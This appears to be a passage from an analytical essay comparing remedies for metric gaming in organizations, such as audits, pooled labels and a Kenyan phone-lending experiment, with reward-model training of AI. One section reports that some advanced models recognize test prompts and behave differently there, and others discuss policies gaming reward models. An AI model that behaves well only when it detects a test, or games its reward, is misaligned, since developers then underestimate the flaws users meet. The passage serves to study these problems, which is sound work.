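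Random weights can do harm in best-of-n. If three answers score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (8, 8) for accuracy and clarity, best-of-n with equal weights selects the third. If a coin toss decides which criterion counts, it always selects one of the other two, because each has the highest score on one criterion. The caseworker has to divide her time before the toss, whereas best-of-n chooses an answer after it.

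Even staff who dislike risk do not always respond to random weights. Ederer and colleagues point out that tossing a coin to decide which task counts would not work in a related model by MacDonald and Marx, in which effort changes only the chance of succeeding at a task. Suppose a caseworker wins a fixed prize if she passes a test on whichever of two tasks the coin selects. She wins half the time whether her chances of passing are 90 percent on one task and 10 percent on the other, or 50 percent on both. Because the prize is also the same, she faces the same risk and has no reason to balance her preparation. Random weights are therefore unlikely to help much in an organization that grades people only as pass or fail.

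### Audits that reach the reward

The threat of an audit can change people's behavior before any audit takes place. In Indonesia, the threat seems to have mattered more than an early visit from the auditors. In training, an answer becomes less probable only after that answer or a similar one has earned a lower reward, so a threat that the developer never carries out changes nothing. Telling a language model in the prompt that somebody will check its answer may well change the answer, because the model has learned from human writing. But this effect comes from the prompt and would occur even if nobody checked.

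If the audit result enters the reward, the deterrence formula carries over to trained models. Suppose people check a random 5 percent of answers during training and deduct 20 points from each flawed one. A flawed answer then loses 1 point on average. Training will discourage a trick that adds 0.8 points to the score, but not one that adds 1.5.

Developers cannot make up for rare checks simply by raising the penalty, just as courts cannot fine people more than they own. If people check 5% of answers, a 20-point deduction for using a trick produces an average loss of 1 point per answer that uses it. If the developer caps rewards at 5 points either way to keep training stable, the deduction shrinks to 5 points and the average loss to 0.25. Rare tricks are also likely to escape notice. If one answer in 200 uses a trick, 4,000 answers contain about 20 examples, and people check only about one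 of them.

There is some evidence that random checks work in training. Rentschler and Roberts gave their evaluator the true answer to a tenth of the mathematics problems, and accuracy held steady. This was in effect a random audit whose result counted toward the reward.

An audit can change the reward more slowly if the developer uses its findings as labels to retrain the reward model. It can also lead the developer to stop the run, which doesn't change the distortion curve but ends training closer to the peak. Unless the audit has one of these effects, it leaves the policy unchanged.

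Audits tend to shift problems elsewhere, and this also carries over to trained models. If checkers look only at whether an answer cites a source, a model can avoid the penalty by citing an irrelevant one.

### When a model recognizes a test

Polluters in the United States could cut emissions on monitored days because they knew the schedule. It has become less safe for developers to assume that a model cannot similarly tell a test from ordinary use. During 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside researchers reported that some advanced models could often distinguish test prompts from real ones, and sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test. In some experiments, changing whether a model treated a situation as a test also changed its behavior, though the effect varied between models and tests. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what influenced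 its answer.

The problem can arise without any plan to deceive. If developers penalize a flaw only on prompts with some telltale feature, such as an obviously invented company, training may reduce it on those prompts and leave it in place on others.

Suppose a model gives flawed answers to 2 percent of the prompts it treats as tests and 10 percent of the others. If it treats 80 percent of test prompts and 5 percent of real prompts as tests, the developer will measure a flaw rate of 3.6 percent, while the rate for users will be 9.6 percent. Adding more test prompts of the same kind would make the developer's estimate more precise without correcting the error.

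Research on inspections also applies to trained models. If a manager chooses which files to recheck after staff have closed them, staff can't know in advance which work will be checked. A developer can likewise check a random sample of real conversations, as far as users' privacy allows. Zou's comparison of monitored and unmonitored days suggests that developers could also check whether a model behaves differently in tests by comparing its flaw rate there with the rate in a sample of similar real requests. Neither method is enough for behavior that would be dangerous the first time it happened, so testers also need artificial situations that closely resemble real ones.

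### Several indicators from one set of records

The formula that Afrin and Shihab use for correlated errors is ordinary algebra, so it applies to any measures that estimate the same thing. It is especially useful for indicators that an organization calculates from a single set of records.

Suppose the benefits office judges how promptly a team works by its average time to close a claim, the share it closes within a month and the number still open. All three figures depend on dates that caseworkers enter. Assume that each figure's error has a variance of 1 on a common scale and that any two errors have a correlation of 0.8. The manager could add a fourth figure from the same records, or a survey of claimants about how long they waited. The survey's error also has a variance of 1 but is uncorrelated with the others.

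| Evidence on promptness | Variance of the error |
|---|---|
| One figure from the records | 1.00 |
| Average of three figures from the records | 0.87 |
| Average of four figures from the records | 0.85 |
| Three figures from the records and the survey, with half the weight on the survey | 0.47 |

The fourth figure is almost worthless, while the survey nearly halves the remaining error.

The finding that agreement between measures cannot reveal an error they share carries over too. If a caseworker enters a false closing date, all three figures improve, so a manager who compares them will find nothing wrong. Afrin and Shihab recommend outside checks that work by different mechanisms, such as a program that can verify an answer exactly and a judge that is not in the ensemble. England's survey of emergency patients was such a check because it did not rely on the hospitals' own records.

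A manager who uses old data to estimate the correlation between the measures' errors will probably underestimate it. Before any bonus depends on closing dates, wrong dates are mostly slips, and the errors they cause may be small compared with the other errors in each measure. Once the bonus is in place, staff have a reason to alter the dates, and the shared part of the error grows. Manheim adds that a new data source can delay gaming just because it is new, but may also fail in ways that are harder to foresee.

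### Old labels and retired indicators

Wolf and colleagues got their best results by training the reward model on labels from every round. A label records that somebody preferred one piece of text to another, which remains true whatever text later policies produce. But a retired indicator measures what staff are doing now. If the manager starts paying for correct decisions but keeps some of the old bonus for closures, staff can keep splitting claims to earn what remains of it.

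A file that an experienced caseworker has rechecked is the closest thing an office has to a label. If the office builds a formula to predict which cases were wrongly closed, it should use rechecked files from every year. The older ones include tricks that staff have since abandoned, so the formula can still catch those tricks if they return. Old files become misleading when the entitlement rules change, as old labels do when a developer changes the instructions to raters.

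Pooling may also stabilize a rule that people respond to, as it did for the manager who kept re-estimating the weight on closures. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated an agency that makes decisions about people based on three kinds of behavior. The most informative kind was also the easiest to change. A rule fitted to people's natural behavior had an average squared error of 0.25 before people responded to it and about 4,200 afterward.

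The agency then repeatedly refitted the rule to the latest behavior. The weight on the easily changed behavior swung between high and low, and after 1,000 rounds the error still alternated between about 8,400 and 1,100. Under the simulation's settings, giving everybody the same decision would have produced an error of about 10. Yet each new rule looked accurate on the data used to fit it, with an error below 2.

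Pooling can dampen such swings, though Björkegren and colleagues note that the agency might still end up with a worse rule than if it had predicted people's responses. The settings were chosen to show how much damage gaming can do, so the size of the errors doesn't indicate what to expect in a typical case. But the swings show why the lesson about pooling is worth applying to evidence about people's behavior, though it does not justify continuing to pay for a gamed indicator.

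### Starting again with people who remember

In the same retraining experiment, the most reliable starting point for each round was the original policy. A developer can restore it by loading a saved copy, which contains nothing from later training, including any ways the last policy learned to game the reward model. The new run can learn these again only if the new reward model still rewards them.

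An organization can't restore its staff to an earlier state, as developers can with a saved copy of a model. A caseworker who learned to split claims still knows how after the manager has fixed the measure, and can do it again if the rules ever allow it. Knowledge of one measure can also help staff game the next, as when US job training centers turned their attention to the new three-month date.

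Replacing the staff would be a poor substitute for a reset, because it is expensive, loses the skill that honest caseworkers have built up, and lets newcomers learn the tricks from whoever remains. Resetting a policy also discards useful learning, but a developer can keep the later policy and compare the two. Wolf and colleagues started partway between earlier policies by averaging the policies' parameters, which has no counterpart in an office.

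The finding that badly overoptimized policies often failed to recover does not carry over directly to organizations, because staff do not lose variety in their behavior as those policies did. A caseworker who splits claims still remembers how to settle a claim properly, so she can change her work on the day her manager changes the rules. She also remembers how to split claims, which makes it easier for her to resume gaming later.

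### Arguments that cover both settings

Manheim writes mainly about human systems, but he bases his advice on general ways measures fail, which he and Scott Garrabrant classified in 2018. He weighs each remedy against its effects on fairness, trust, simplicity and the speed of feedback. Some of these concerns don't apply in training, because nobody has to persuade a policy that its reward is fair or explain to it how the reward works.

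Keeping a measure secret can help a manager, but it helps a model developer only if the measure stays out of the reward. Manheim warns that a secret measure becomes less secret over time, as people work out from their rewards what the manager is counting. In training, a policy never receives the reward model's formula, but thousands of updates fit its answers to that formula anyway.

He also advises designers to imagine how people might game a measure before they adopt it. This works better for developers than for managers, because developers can test a new reward model by training a trial policy against it, reading the highest-scoring answers and then deleting the policy. If a manager tries a new bonus on real staff, they will remember what they learned from it.

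*Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) recommends that companies use a range of measures, submit to outside audits, combine numbers with qualitative accounts and involve the people a system affects, all of which are familiar remedies in organizations. Most of this advice is about the company that runs the system, and the lessons from organizations apply most directly there. The advice will improve the trained model only if the company acts on what it learns, for example by changing the reward or delaying a release.

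Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, address gaming through the choice of prediction rule. They model people who spend effort or money to alter the data behind a prediction, and they propose judging each possible rule by how well it would predict after people had responded to it. The designer must therefore know how much effort or money each kind of gaming takes, which is hard to find out in practice.

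### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues measured those costs in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. They built an app that resembled those of digital lenders, which decide whether to make small loans based on how applicants use their phones. In one case of gaming that the researchers cite, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out such a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a single day and vanished.

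The app recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use. In the first weeks, participants earned the same whatever they did, so the app recorded their natural behavior. The researchers then offered randomly chosen rewards for single behaviors. One offer paid 12 shillings for every incoming call in a week, up to 250 shillings. People found it easier to change their outgoing calls and texts than their incoming ones, and easier to change texts than calls. They also found it easier to change the average length of their calls than the variation in length.

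The researchers used these responses to estimate how people would react to any set of weights. In their model, each person has a difficulty score for changing a behavior, and they change it by its weight in the rule divided by that score. If a text has a weight of 6 and the difficulty is 2 for one person and 3 for another, the first sends three extra texts and the second sends two. Their scores rise by 18 and 12 points, although nothing else about them has changed. The method chooses weights that predict well after people make such changes, so it tends to rely less on behavior that some people can change easily.

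In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some of them also saw how the rule worked. Disclosing the rule reduced the performance of standard rules by 23 percent and that of the adjusted rules by 9.3 percent. The standard errors were 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so neither figure is precise. The estimates also differ between versions of the paper. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reported losses of 23 and about 8 percent, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) reported 17 and 6 percent. In all three versions, the adjusted rules lost much less performance than the standard ones.

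The experiment combines some strengths of both kinds of study. It involved real people, measured separately the characteristics the app was meant to predict, and varied the incentives at random. But it did not trace a full distortion curve, because the model assumes that people's responses grow in proportion to the reward. The average weekly payment was also close to the size of a typical digital loan at the time, about $4.80. People who could gain a month's wages might look for tricks that aren't worth the effort for a few dollars.

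The approach should suit developers, who can train trial policies to see how answers change under different rewards. Envelope sampling already does something similar by searching for answers that training would make common under many possible corrections. But the Kenyan app had a fixed list of behaviors, whereas a policy can produce kinds of answers that did not appear in any trial.

Björkegren and colleagues criticize the common practice of keeping a rule secret and retraining it after people have gamed it, because the designer learns about gaming only by making bad decisions. A model developer can make these mistakes during training, on answers that no user sees, but a lender makes them on real loans and a benefits office on real claims. Even a rough prediction of how people will respond to a rule is therefore more useful to the lender and the benefits office than to the developer.

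### Remedy by remedy

In the table, "no result" means that the studies in that setting offer no finding to carry over.

| Remedy | Assumption behind the result | From organizations to training | From training to organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | A fault has consequences when somebody finds it | Yes, if the finding changes the reward or stops the run; a threat alone does nothing | Some support, from one experiment where the right answers were known |
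| Surprise checks | Nobody can tell a check from ordinary work | Only if the model cannot recognize the test | No result |
| Indicators of neglected work | The new indicator covers something the old ones missed | Yes, where qualities compete for limited space or a limited KL budget | Yes, but somebody has to notice what is missing |
| Averaging similar measures | Their errors are largely unrelated | No result | Yes, including the limit: figures from one source share errors |
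| Random weights | People dislike risk and act before the draw | No, when training maximizes average reward; harmful in best-of-n | No result |
| Secret measures | People cannot infer the measure from their rewards | Only for checks that stay out of the reward | No result |
| Weaker incentives or distance penalties | Less pressure brings less gaming | Yes, with the same risk of losing real improvement | The principle carries over, but not the formulas |
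| Pooling old labels | Old evidence remains true | No result | Yes for rechecked files; no for retired indicators that still affect pay |
| Resetting the policy | Nothing learned in the last round survives | No result | No, because staff remember |
| Discretionary bonuses | Staff trust the employer to pay | No, because the reward is automatic | Only a warning that judges short of time are easy to mislead |
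| Predicting the response to a rule | The designer can measure responses in advance | Probably, through trial runs | Probably, though the best evidence already comes from people |
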